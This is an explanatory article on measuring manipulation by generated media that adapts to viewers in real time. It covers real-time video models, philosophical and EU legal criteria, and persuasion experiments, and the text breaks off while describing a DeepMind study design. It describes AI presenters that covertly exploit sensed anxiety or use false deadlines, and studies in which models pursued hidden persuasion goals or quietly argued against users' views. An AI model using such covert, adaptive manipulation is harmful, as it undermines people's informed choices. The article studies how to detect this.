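# Measuring manipulation when generated media adapts to each viewer in real time

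## Generated media that changes while a person watches

Adaptive generated media is text, sound, images or video that a generative model changes during an interaction in response to the person receiving it. Static messages, such as leaflets and recorded advertisements, stay the same however the audience responds. Chatbots have adapted text in this way for years. Speech followed, and video has too since about the end of 2025. The concern is that a system that can detect when an approach is failing on a particular person, and switch to another, could influence that person more than the same material would without adaptation. It could also do so by bad means. Experiments can settle whether adaptation increases influence, but whether the means are bad also depends on what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentives,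 intent, covertness and harm.

### A sales pitch as a loop

In an invented example, a generated presenter in a shopping app offers Ana a year of a meal-planning service for $120. She has left her camera and microphone on.

When the price is mentioned, Ana says "hm", pauses for two seconds and glances off the screen. The sensors record the sound, the silence and the change in gaze, but not the reason for them. Software then makes an inference, or guess, about her state from these signals. Perhaps $120 is too much for her, but she may also distrust the presenter or have heard the doorbell. The model generates new material based on this guess, in which the presenter slows down, smiles and says that the plan comes to $10 a month. Ana looks back and asks how she would cancel. This observed result updates the guess, since someone who asks about cancelling is probably still considering the purchase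 and worried about a long commitment. The presenter's next sentence can address that worry, and the loop repeats.

The same loop can produce an accurate sentence or a false one. The presenter might state the cancellation terms correctly, or might falsely announce that the offer expires in ten minutes.

Some systems divide these steps among separate modules for recognizing speech, choosing words, and animating the face. Others use a single neural network for all of them, which may leave no written guess about Ana's state for an auditor to inspect. An experimenter can still observe the system's inputs and outputs.

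Let p be the information a system has about a person beforehand, x₁, x₂, x₃ successive pieces of material, and r₁, r₂, r₃ the person's reactions to them. A closed-loop system chooses the next piece by a rule f that uses the reactions: x₄ = f(p, x₁, r₁, x₂, r₂, x₃, r₃). An open-loop system does not use the reactions, though it may use p in elaborate ways.

### What the system uses, and when

Static tailoring relies on p alone. Before Ana opens the app, the seller knows that she is 34, has two children and buys organic food, so the presenter begins with school lunches. Her neighbor gets a different opening, but neither pitch changes once it starts.

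In a conversation, the system also uses the reactions a person chooses to give. When Ana says that the price is high, the presenter answers her objection, but she at least knows what she has told the system. Every chatbot adapts in this way, and most of the direct experimental evidence is about this kind of adaptation.

With passive sensing, generated media can respond to reactions that viewers give off without meaning to communicate, such as gaze, facial expression, a catch in the voice or pulse. Artists have even let a viewer's brain signals alter a film. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026), a chapter on glasses that mix generated objects into the wearer's surroundings, gives an extreme example. A man wearing such glasses sits in a coffeehouse. While he is looking elsewhere, the system adds a photorealistic couple at the next table,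 who start to chat within earshot. Once his gaze or pupils show that he is listening, the couple start talking about a car they have just bought. He never speaks to them, but if his attention sharpens when they mention the engine, they go on to performance, and if it fades when they mention the sound system, they drop the subject.

Conversational replies and passive sensing are both forms of within-session adaptation, in which a person's reactions change the material during the same interaction. Learning a policy across many viewers instead changes the rule f itself. Suppose the seller's records of ten thousand pitches to other people show that a monthly price works better than a discount after a long pause. The system can then use the monthly price on Ana at once. Advertising already does something close to this. *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta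 lets advertisers generate many slightly different versions of an ad, and that its targeting system shows each version to the users most likely to react to it.

The main difficulty for measurement is that a commercial system would probably combine all of these. If Ana subscribes after a pitch from a presenter that had her profile, answered her questions, tracked her face and drew on thousands of earlier sales, we can't tell from the sale alone which of those mattered. The adaptation effect is the difference between the influence of material fitted to her own reactions and that of comparable material that wasn't.

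### Real-time video in December 2026

Until recently, video generation was too slow to take part in such a loop. A standard video diffusion model starts from noise and refines all the frames of a clip together over many passes, so no frame is ready until the whole clip is. Chern, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *LiveTalk* that Sora 2 and Veo 3, then the leading models from OpenAI and Google, took one to two minutes to generate a clip of five to ten seconds. Their research prototype generates video in short blocks. It makes four passes per block, while the slower model it was trained to imitate needed 48. It reached 24.82 frames per second on a single graphics processor, with the first frame in under a second. LiveTalk receives the user's speech or text, but no video of the user. A separate model composes a spoken reply to this input, and the video model animates a face to match.

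A prototype from Alibaba added the viewer's camera as an input in June 2026. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one network that takes in the user's text, voice and video and produces speech and video in units of 160 milliseconds. Each unit covers four frames at 25 frames per second, so new information about the viewer arrives about six times a second. The model-side latency is about 200 milliseconds, measured from when a unit of the user's signal is available to when the matching response is ready to send. An allowance of 350 milliseconds for the network connection in both directions brings the total to about 550 milliseconds. The system keeps processing the viewer's voice and face while the character is talking, so it can break off, shorten or redirect a sentence. The character nods and shifts its gaze while the viewer speaks, and it may comment unprompted on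 an expression or object that comes into view.

The picture in that version measured only 192×336 pixels. A month later, Huang, Wu and colleagues' *Wan-Streamer v0.2* (2026) raised it to 640×368 at the same frame rate and latency by spreading the image generation over several processors. At this resolution, viewers can make out hands, posture and nearby objects. Both papers concentrate on speed and picture quality, and neither examines how accurately the network interprets a viewer's behavior or whether its replies influence anyone.

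Latency figures from different systems are also hard to compare, as *Wan-Streamer v0.1* points out, because some developers time the first packet of sound and others the first frame of video. VASA-1, a talking-face generator, runs at 40 frames per second with a delay of 170 milliseconds, but it only animates speech that another system supplies and does not observe the user. The relevant delay for an adaptation loop is the time between the viewer's reaction and the first change the viewer can see or hear.

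Among products on sale, the closest to Ana's presenter is probably Characters, from the video-generation company Runway. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) says the model builds a conversational figure from one reference image, and that the figure makes facial expressions and gestures while speaking and listening. Developers can connect it to a product catalog. Runway describes the model as audio-driven, which would make it a case of conversational reply rather than passive sensing. In July, the Chinese company Shengshu released a model that accepts camera input as well as voice. It produces 960×540 video at 25 frames per second on consumer graphics cards, according to the technology outlet 机器之心 in *Vidu S1来袭，视频生成迈入实时交互时代* (2026). In September, Google announced an animated face for its conversational AI, which *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with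 Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) describes as a "near real-time visual presence".

The video-agent company Tavus has another model in preview. Tavus' *Griffin* page reports that 48 percent of the people who talked to it on live video calls thought it was a real person. This figure measures realism. It is relevant to manipulation only if believing the presenter is human changes what people agree to, which would need to be measured separately.

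Patent applications are weaker evidence than products or prototypes, since companies file for many things they never build. Microsoft's application *Near Real-Time Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enhancement of Video or Augmented Reality (AR)* (2026) was filed in April 2025 and became public on October 29, 2026. It covers a system that picks out words in a live speech, replaces them in both sound and picture according to the individual user's profile, and smooths the joins. Microsoft aims to solve a mild problem, filler words and colloquialisms, but the method would let two people watch the same speech and hear different words. The tailoring is fast but static, because the profile guides the replacement and the method in the application's summary has no step that takes in the viewer's reaction.

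The November 2026 news reports about a personalized Google television channel concerned another patent application, "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User", which Google filed in May 2025. The sample prompts quoted by Koebler instruct a video model to cast the user as the protagonist, follow the format of the user's most-watched videos and keep to preferred genres. An advertising server then inserts commercials. Barmack (2026), in *Google's Insane TV Patent Filing*, adds that the channel would adjust what it shows to the viewer's behavior. That would make it a slow closed loop, perhaps adapting from one program to the next, with each program tailored in advance. A patent examiner has issued a final rejection, finding that the claims merely combined ideas from earlier patents. Google has until March 2027 to amend or appeal, and Barmack found no indication that a launch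 is near.

### The "AI manipulation problem"

Rosenberg argues that the feedback loop sets this technology apart from earlier targeted media. His "AI manipulation problem" arises when a system influences a person, detects the reaction, adjusts its tactics, and repeats these steps to reach its objective. He compares this to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature and switches the heater on or off until the room reaches the temperature the homeowner set. In the manipulation loop, a sponsor sets the goal, such as the purchase of a car. Cameras and microphones measure the person's reactions, and a generative model uses them to adjust how it influences the person. Rosenberg thinks the result could be the most effective form of targeted manipulation yet developed, and he proposes banning real-time loops in which AI agents optimize their persuasive impact.

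Human salespeople have always watched a customer's face and adjusted their pitch, but Rosenberg distinguishes the AI agent from them by listing asymmetries between it and the customer. The agent may hold a detailed profile of the customer, who knows nothing true about the agent. It can read her emotions and display fabricated ones of its own. It can also keep a record of which tactics worked on her across many encounters, even if she believes she met a different character each time.

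The chapter supports all this with reasoning and imagined cases, and the thermostat analogy makes its argument look stronger than it is. A thermostat measures the temperature it is meant to control, and a heater reliably makes a room warmer. With Ana, a glance away from the screen is a poor measure of her willingness to buy, and the line about $10 a month may annoy her. A feedback loop with a bad sensor and unpredictable effects can end up reacting to noise and do no better than a well-written script. But it does not have to be right every time, because a small advantage at each exchange could add up over a long conversation, or over years of them.

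Several of the asymmetries would remain without the loop. A system can exploit a customer's profile, or overwhelm her with facts she cannot check, while ignoring her reactions. So the claim to test is that the loop itself adds influence, which is narrower than the chapter's rhetoric. An experiment could keep the system's knowledge, fluency and material the same, cut only the link between the person's reactions and the next output, and measure whether the system's influence falls. If it hardly falls, a ban on loops would target the wrong feature, and rules on profiling or false statements would probably protect people better.

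### Reading the results of an experiment

Suppose a computer randomly assigns 200 people in a trial of Ana's presenter, 100 to the adaptive version and 100 to a fixed pitch. If people chose for themselves, the two groups would differ from the start. Those willing to leave a camera on might be more trusting, or more interested in meal plans. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody measured.

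Suppose 30 of the 100 viewers in the adaptive group subscribe, compared with 20 of the 100 in the fixed group. The adaptive group's rate is 10 percentage points higher, which is a 50 percent increase over the fixed group's rate. Journalists often confuse these two measures.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of subscribing are the number of people who did divided by the number who did not, so 30/70, or 0.43, against 20/80, or 0.25. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. Statisticians like the measure because it suits the standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, but it is easy to misread 1.71 as meaning that people were 71 percent more likely to subscribe. The difference in percentage points also depends on the starting rate. If only 2 percent of people bought after the fixed pitch, the same odds ratio would correspond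 to an increase to about 3.4 percent, or 1.4 points.

Chance alone will produce some difference between any two groups, and a confidence interval expresses the resulting uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true difference. In this trial, the interval for the difference is roughly −2 to 22 points, and the interval for the odds ratio is 0.89 to 3.29. The results are therefore compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the one found. "No significant difference" in a study of this size is far from proof that the presenter is harmless. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 6 and 14 points.

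Even a narrow interval doesn't explain why the groups differ. Random assignment accounts for differences between the people but not for differences between the pitches. If the adaptive presenter also talked for longer, the 10-point difference includes any effect of the extra time.

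## Deciding when influence counts as manipulation

Suppose two adaptive versions of Ana's presenter each win 30 subscribers per 100 viewers, compared with 20 for a fixed pitch. One version answers objections with accurate facts about price and cancellation. The other looks for viewers who seem worried about their children and makes them more worried. A trial that counts subscriptions gives both versions the same score. A questionnaire about attitudes to the product may also score them the same, because a well-informed viewer and a frightened one can both move from 40 to 60 on a 100-point scale.

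A tester needs to choose a criterion for manipulation before the trial starts, because the criterion determines which data to collect. A criterion that involves secrecy requires asking viewers what they noticed while they still remember it, and one that involves harm may require contacting them again months later. A tester who chooses the criterion afterwards could also settle, even in good faith, on the one that gives the expected answer.

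The main criteria for manipulation give different answers in cases like this one. When the presenter mentions school lunches, Ana frowns, and the software labels her anxious. The presenter then tells her that about one in five American children has obesity, which is true, and she subscribes. Viewers who look relaxed hear about recipes instead of the statistic.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the person decides. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying. The weakness may be a bias that nearly everyone shares, or one person's particular fears or money troubles.

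On this account, Ana's case looks like manipulation even though she hears the statistic and knows that the presenter wants a sale. She doesn't know that her frown triggered the statistic, and nothing on the screen would let her find out. To establish this, a tester needs a log showing that the statistic follows anxious faces, and an interview in which Ana explains why she thinks the presenter brought it up.

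The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a related definition by the philosopher Alan Strudler, in which manipulation changes behavior through a chain of events that works only because the person is unaware of it. An experimenter could test for this by telling half of the anxious-looking viewers that the software chose the statistic because they seemed worried. If sales fell among those viewers, the influence depended at least partly on secrecy. If sales did not fall, the result would be harder to interpret, since fear can persist after people learn who provoked it and why.

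The standard objection to the hidden-influence view is that guilt trips and nagging are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who uses such tactics is usually trying to hide the strategy and failing, so the manipulation is only attempted. That reply seems strained when a presenter asks Ana five times whether she cares about her children's health, because she may see exactly what is going on and still give in.

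### Faulty beliefs, attention and emotions

Other definitions are based on how the influence affects reasoning. The simplest defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but it is hard to define "bypass" without making the category too narrow or too broad. Almost nothing qualifies if the influence has to work like an idealized subliminal message, with no deliberation at all. If any influence that isn't rational qualifies, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview both count as manipulation.

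In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a more specific standard. A manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of the norms for those states. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A tester can examine all three in Ana's case.

The statistic is true, but it may still leave Ana with a false belief. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* gives the example of someone who tells you about real recent plane crashes to stop you from flying. To test for this effect, the experimenter could ask Ana to estimate her own children's risk and how much the meal plan would reduce it. If anxious viewers who hear the statistic give much less accurate estimates than similar viewers who don't, the statistic has misled them. The experimenter could also ask what Ana considered before subscribing, to check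 whether the statistic drew her attention away from the price and the cancellation terms.

Emotion is the hardest of the three, because no instrument can measure how frightened a mother of two should be by a one-in-five risk. A workable substitute is to compare her fear with that of similar viewers who receive the same statistic along with a fair account of what raises and lowers the risk, though someone still has to decide what a fair account includes.

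Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. Some, including Noggle in 1996, ask whether the influencer regards the induced state as faulty, while others ask whether it is faulty. The second, objective test is easier to apply to a generative model because the tester doesn't have to find out the model's standard for how much fear is appropriate.

Definitions based on faulty mental states miss cases of pressure. If the presenter looks hurt whenever Ana hesitates, she may subscribe just to end the awkwardness, even though her beliefs are accurate and her view of the risk is sensible. Some philosophers therefore count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. This definition doesn't explain what the two have in common, but a tester can still look for both.

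### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes four concepts on which definitions of manipulation can differ and reviews ways to measure each. Much of the evidence needed for these measurements comes from outside the viewing session.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. Researchers can draw this as a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to their effects and on to its reward. If the seller trains the presenter on completed sales, and frightened parents buy more, a path runs from the statistic through Ana's fear to the reward. That path is an incentive to frighten parents, though the system may never have learned to act on it. A model can also learn fear appeals by imitating human writing, so the training data matter as well as the reward.

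In the paper's sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behavior will affect an objective, which does not require consciousness. Kenton and colleagues propose testing for agency by checking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. An experimenter could adapt this test by training a copy of the presenter on simulated viewers who buy less when frightened. If the copy drops the statistic, the original was probably using it because it worked; otherwise, habit is a better explanation.

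*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests other ways to establish intent. A court could impute it from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or could ask whether the effect was foreseeable, as in negligence. Foreseeability may be the most practical test for an auditor. If the seller's own trials showed that the statistic was most effective at selling to anxious parents, the auditor would not need to interpret the network's internal states.

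Covertness seems easier to measure because testers can ask people what they noticed, though people may misunderstand how a system works. Testers should start with an open question, since asking "Did it respond to your mood?" invites a yes. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* classifies influence that a person knows about as persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't, which also leaves no good category for open tactics. A guilt trip that Ana recognizes and resents would count as coercion, even though she remains free to close the app.

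To measure harm, the tester needs to know how Ana would have fared without the pitch. Her state before the pitch is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and many changes are good for them. A control group gives a better one, but someone still has to judge which changes are harmful. The tester can partly solve this by asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much they would like to spend on subscriptions this month, and afterwards whether they approve of what they did. Judging harm by their answers depends less on the tester's values, although successful manipulation may also have caused the approval.

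Ana's case probably scores high on incentive, intent and covertness. Whether she was harmed is unclear, because she may cook from the plan every week and be glad she signed up. If so, the presenter's influence would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires harm. The paper does not settle on a single definition, so a tester using this framework should report the four findings separately.

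### Process harm and outcome harm

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, which comes from the result of persuasion, from process harm, which the way the persuasion works does to a person's autonomy or reasoning. On this account, manipulation always involves process harm, whatever the outcome, so a customer can be satisfied and still have been manipulated. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, sound arguments for a healthier diet might lead someone into an eating disorder.

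They give several reasons for focusing on the process. Outcomes depend heavily on circumstances that a developer cannot foresee. For example, advice to count calories may help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more readily that manipulative methods are wrong than that a particular outcome is bad. Because manipulation makes it harder for people to choose well, curbing it may also prevent many harmful outcomes.

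Adaptation does not count against a system under this approach. El-Sayed and colleagues find little process harm in personalization itself, and give the example of suggesting a break from work to someone with a history of burnout. Rational persuasion involves some adaptation to the audience, because arguments in language a listener can't follow may amount to disguised manipulation. But personalization can make a manipulative technique more effective, as in their example of fearmongering aimed at a person prone to anxiety.

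Whether Ana's presenter resembles the burnout advice or the fearmongering depends on why her anxiety matters. The statistic might answer a concern she already had if she frowned because she was worried about her children's diet, but it exploited her state if the software selected it because anxious people are easier to pressure. The presenter says the same sentence in both cases, so someone who rates a transcript without the sensor log will see a true statement about children's health and may find nothing wrong with it.

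*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper, uses two proxies in its text-chat experiments: propensity, the frequency of manipulative cues, for process harm, and efficacy, the change in beliefs and behavior, for outcome harm. The team calls the second measure *persuasive* efficacy because some of the change may come from legitimate argument. Like the subscription count, efficacy cannot distinguish the honest presenter from the frightening one without further evidence.

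### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act bans influence only when both the process and the outcome are bad. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers harmful exploitation of certain groups' vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since February 2, 2025. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that same month, explain how the Commission interprets each element of the bans. The guidelines are non-binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a summary by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator.

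Article 5(1)(a) applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples include images too brief to notice, background sound that raises anxiety, and a synthetic voice that impersonates a relative. No human has to intend the manipulation, because a system may learn such techniques from its training data or from human feedback. Incidental manipulation doesn't qualify if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

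In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to Ana's case, an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it considers openly analyzing customers' emotions to give them better support to be persuasion. The obesity statistic is true, but that would not protect the seller. The guidelines cite EU consumer case law in which even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision.

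The technique must also have the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior, which means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Regulators can act before the effect occurs if they can show that it is likely.

A randomized trial can supply part of this evidence. Leaving chance aside, a 10-point rise in subscriptions means that the adaptive pitch changed the decisions of at least ten viewers in a hundred, although nobody can identify which viewers. The rise does not show impairment, because honest information also changes decisions. The Commission describes an informed decision as one in which people understand their options, the risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on their own behavior, so a trial could also test that understanding. Ana might answer questions about the meal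 plan correctly but not know why she heard that statistic.

Regulators normally apply this test to the average member of the targeted group. That works badly for adaptive media, which may manipulate one viewer but not the next. The Commission allows authorities to examine the effect on a specific individual when the average person is a poor guide, as with highly personalized manipulation. An auditor would then need a record of what each person saw, and averages across a trial might hide the people who were manipulated.

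The final element is significant harm, which may be physical, psychological or financial. Relevant factors include its severity, duration, reversibility and cumulative effects, and the vulnerability of the people affected. The number of people affected also counts, but the Commission adds that the effect on each individual must still be material and significant. A technique used to sell a $120 subscription would rarely meet that standard, even if a million people bought one. The same technique might easily meet it if used to sell a ruinous loan, or an ineffective treatment to someone seriously ill. *Manipulation and the AI Act* points to a harder case, in which trivial losses of an evening on a platform add up to years.

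Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation, instead of requiring a particular technique. The system must also materially distort behavior and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban does not require proof that the system appreciably impaired an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

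Ana's passing anxiety probably falls outside this list. The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances, which anyone may experience, although exploiting them may still breach Article 5(1)(a). Some temporary circumstances do count, including unemployment and heavy debt. A long-term anxiety disorder might count as a disability. Camera footage isn't enough to reliably distinguish a disorder from passing anxiety, so a tester would need to recruit people whose circumstances are known and check whether the system treats them differently.

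Researchers can study banned techniques before a product goes on sale, because the Act excludes research and development at that stage. The exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so a seller couldn't avoid the ban by calling a live launch an experiment.

### The Code of Practice and consumer law

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, treats harmful manipulation as a risk to society. It is one of four systemic risks that makers of the most capable models should assess. The risk is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior in large populations, or among people who make high-stakes decisions. Akbulut and colleagues say both the Act and the Code define manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They include process harm in their own tests because a developer can observe a model's behavior before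 release, and because manipulative behavior may predict harmful outcomes. The outcomes they measure fall short of significant harm, since deliberately inflicting that on volunteers would be unethical.

Consumer law requires less proof than the AI Act. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a regulator need only show that an unfair practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision about a purchase. If Ana's presenter falsely announced that an offer would expire in ten minutes, the regulator would not have to prove serious harm.

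On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to replace that directive. The new law would keep the directive's substance, apply directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific obligations (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). It would ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). The proposal also covers personalized pricing and AI agents that act for consumers (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

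The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council had taken no position on it when the Commission published it. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), four legal scholars welcome much of the text but want parts of it clarified. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well against AI agents and personalized prices, the areas closest to adaptive media.

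### Developers' capability thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The frameworks describe how each company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, often by naming a capability level that triggers extra precautions.

Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The level covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, when severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro includes early results from the tests by Akbulut and colleagues.

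OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked it as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

There are arguments for and against setting a threshold for manipulation. The revised OpenAI framework concentrated on severe harms that are sudden or irreversible, while manipulation usually causes harm gradually, through many small effects. Companies can use usage rules and monitoring to respond to those effects as they appear. But a policy on political campaigning does not measure what a model can do, and a company without a threshold has less reason to run expensive trials with human participants before release.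 Companies revise these frameworks often, so any statement that a model falls below a threshold should give the framework's version and date.

DeepMind's level concerns severe harm on a large scale, so Ana's presenter could manipulate her while staying far below it. A model that tests below that level may still be unfit to sell meal plans to worried parents.

### What each criterion asks a tester to observe

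| Criterion | What to observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether viewers know why they saw the material, and whether its influence falls when someone tells them | Guilt trips, nagging and other open tactics |
| Faulty belief, attention or emotion | Errors in viewers' estimates, what they weighed, and their fear compared with that of better-informed viewers | Pressure that leaves beliefs accurate |
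| Incentive and intent | Training rewards, the seller's own trials, and whether the system drops a tactic that stops working | Harmful habits that serve no goal |
| Process harm | Manipulative cues, read alongside the sensor log | Whether the cues affected anyone |
| Outcome harm | Later spending, health and regret, compared with a control group | Manipulation that leaves the person no worse off |
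| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The technique, viewers' understanding, changed decisions and the severity of harm | Small individual losses, however many people suffer them |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploitation linked to age, disability or social or economic situation, changed behavior and the severity of harm | Passing anxiety and loneliness |
| DeepMind's 2025 capability level | Size of belief and behavior change in high-stakes settings | Everyday manipulation below the level of severe harm |

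## Choosing what to measure in the viewer

A tester can record whether Ana subscribed, ask how convincing she found the presenter, ask what she now believes about the meal plan, or ask two months later whether she wishes she had kept her $120. A quick question is cheap enough to ask thousands of people, while following people for months is expensive and some of them drop out. All of these measures capture only outcome harm, so evidence of process harm has to come from the material and the sensor log.

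### Ratings

The easiest measure to collect is a rating, such as "How persuasive was this video?" or "How much did it change your mind?" It takes one question, and the tester doesn't need to contact anyone beforehand. But it relies on people knowing what influenced them. A viewer who already wanted a meal plan may call a pitch for one persuasive although it changed nothing. Another viewer may feel pushed, buy the plan, and still call the pitch unpersuasive. A headset experiment, covered in the section on systems that read the viewer's body, found a gap between rated persuasiveness and attitude change.

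*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on self-reports of this kind. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to a chatbot once a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they reported how much it had changed their views and how firmly they still held their original position. Convictions stayed largely stable. People who trusted AI more reported more change, as did more agreeable and more extraverted people, hence the title. These people may have been easier to persuade, or just more willing to credit the conversation with an effect. The study can't separate these explanations, and it had no comparison group without a chatbot.

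### Stated belief

If a tester asks viewers about the same belief before and after a session, the viewers don't have to judge whether the session influenced them. Ana could rate the statement "This plan is worth $120 to me" from 0 to 100 both times, and the tester would compare the average change among viewers with that of a control group. However, viewers have nothing at stake when they answer, and some will change their ratings to please the experimenter.

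A changed belief may also be more accurate than the old one. To find out whether the pitch misled people, the tester needs to ask questions that have correct answers, as with the obesity statistic. Here, those questions are about the total price and the cancellation terms.

Belief measures also miss people who act without changing their minds. Ana may already think the plan is good but have decided that she can't afford it this year. A presenter who gets her to buy it anyway has influenced her a great deal, yet her rating of the plan might not change.

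### Small commitments and spending

Signing a petition is a bigger commitment than giving a rating because it attaches the person's name. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 British adults chatted with AI models about real petitions or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. Participants who said they would sign then had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

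The AI versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective of the eight for producing signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

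With so few conditions, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval around the first runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate link remains possible. Even so, a company that tests its presenter only with attitude questions can't assume the version with the lowest score will also sell the least.

Spending is stronger evidence still, because people give something up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. In many experiments, though, participants spend a bonus they received minutes earlier, which they may part with more easily than $120 from their own account. Like the subscription count, spending rises after honest arguments too.

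### Regret and persistence

Later regret is a closer measure of harm. Suppose four of the 20 people who subscribe after the fixed pitch regret it two months later. The honest adaptive presenter and the frightening one each sell 30 subscriptions, but six of the honest presenter's buyers regret subscribing, compared with 12 of the frightening one's. Compared with the fixed pitch, the honest presenter produces two more regretted purchases per 100 viewers and the frightening one produces eight more.

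Researchers should count regrets among everyone the computer assigned to a pitch, including those who bought nothing. Comparing only buyers loses the benefit of random assignment, because the two pitches may have attracted different kinds of buyer. Cancellations and refund requests are useful alongside the survey, since they don't depend on memory or on willingness to admit a mistake. All of these measures will miss people the pitch left happy with a bad purchase.

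Some influence fades quickly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a longer study, included a test in which people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favorably. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60 percent of the original.

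In the main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. None of the weekly surveys detected an effect, and after eight weeks the shift was 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive chat shifted other participants' views by 0.36 standard deviations.

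That tenfold difference partly reflects what the researchers measured and when. Forty percent of the people assigned to the quiet persuader never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, but they still count in its average. The researchers also measured the open chat's effect immediately, before it could fade, whereas some of the quiet persuader's arguments were weeks old when they measured its effect. The result is still evidence against the idea that small nudges inevitably add up, at least when they are this rare.

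How long an effect lasts doesn't show whether it was manipulative. A false deadline only needs to influence a viewer until they pay, while an accurate explanation can change someone's mind for years.

### The Google DeepMind study

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies with 10,101 people that combined belief measures, small commitments and a count of manipulative cues. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Gemini 3 Pro acted as the persuader in text chat.

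The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups with equal probability. In the first, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative cues. In the second, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to use cues, and they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants in both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The control group turned over flip cards with short written arguments, which were also one-sided, so this group's results show the effect of a slanted static message.

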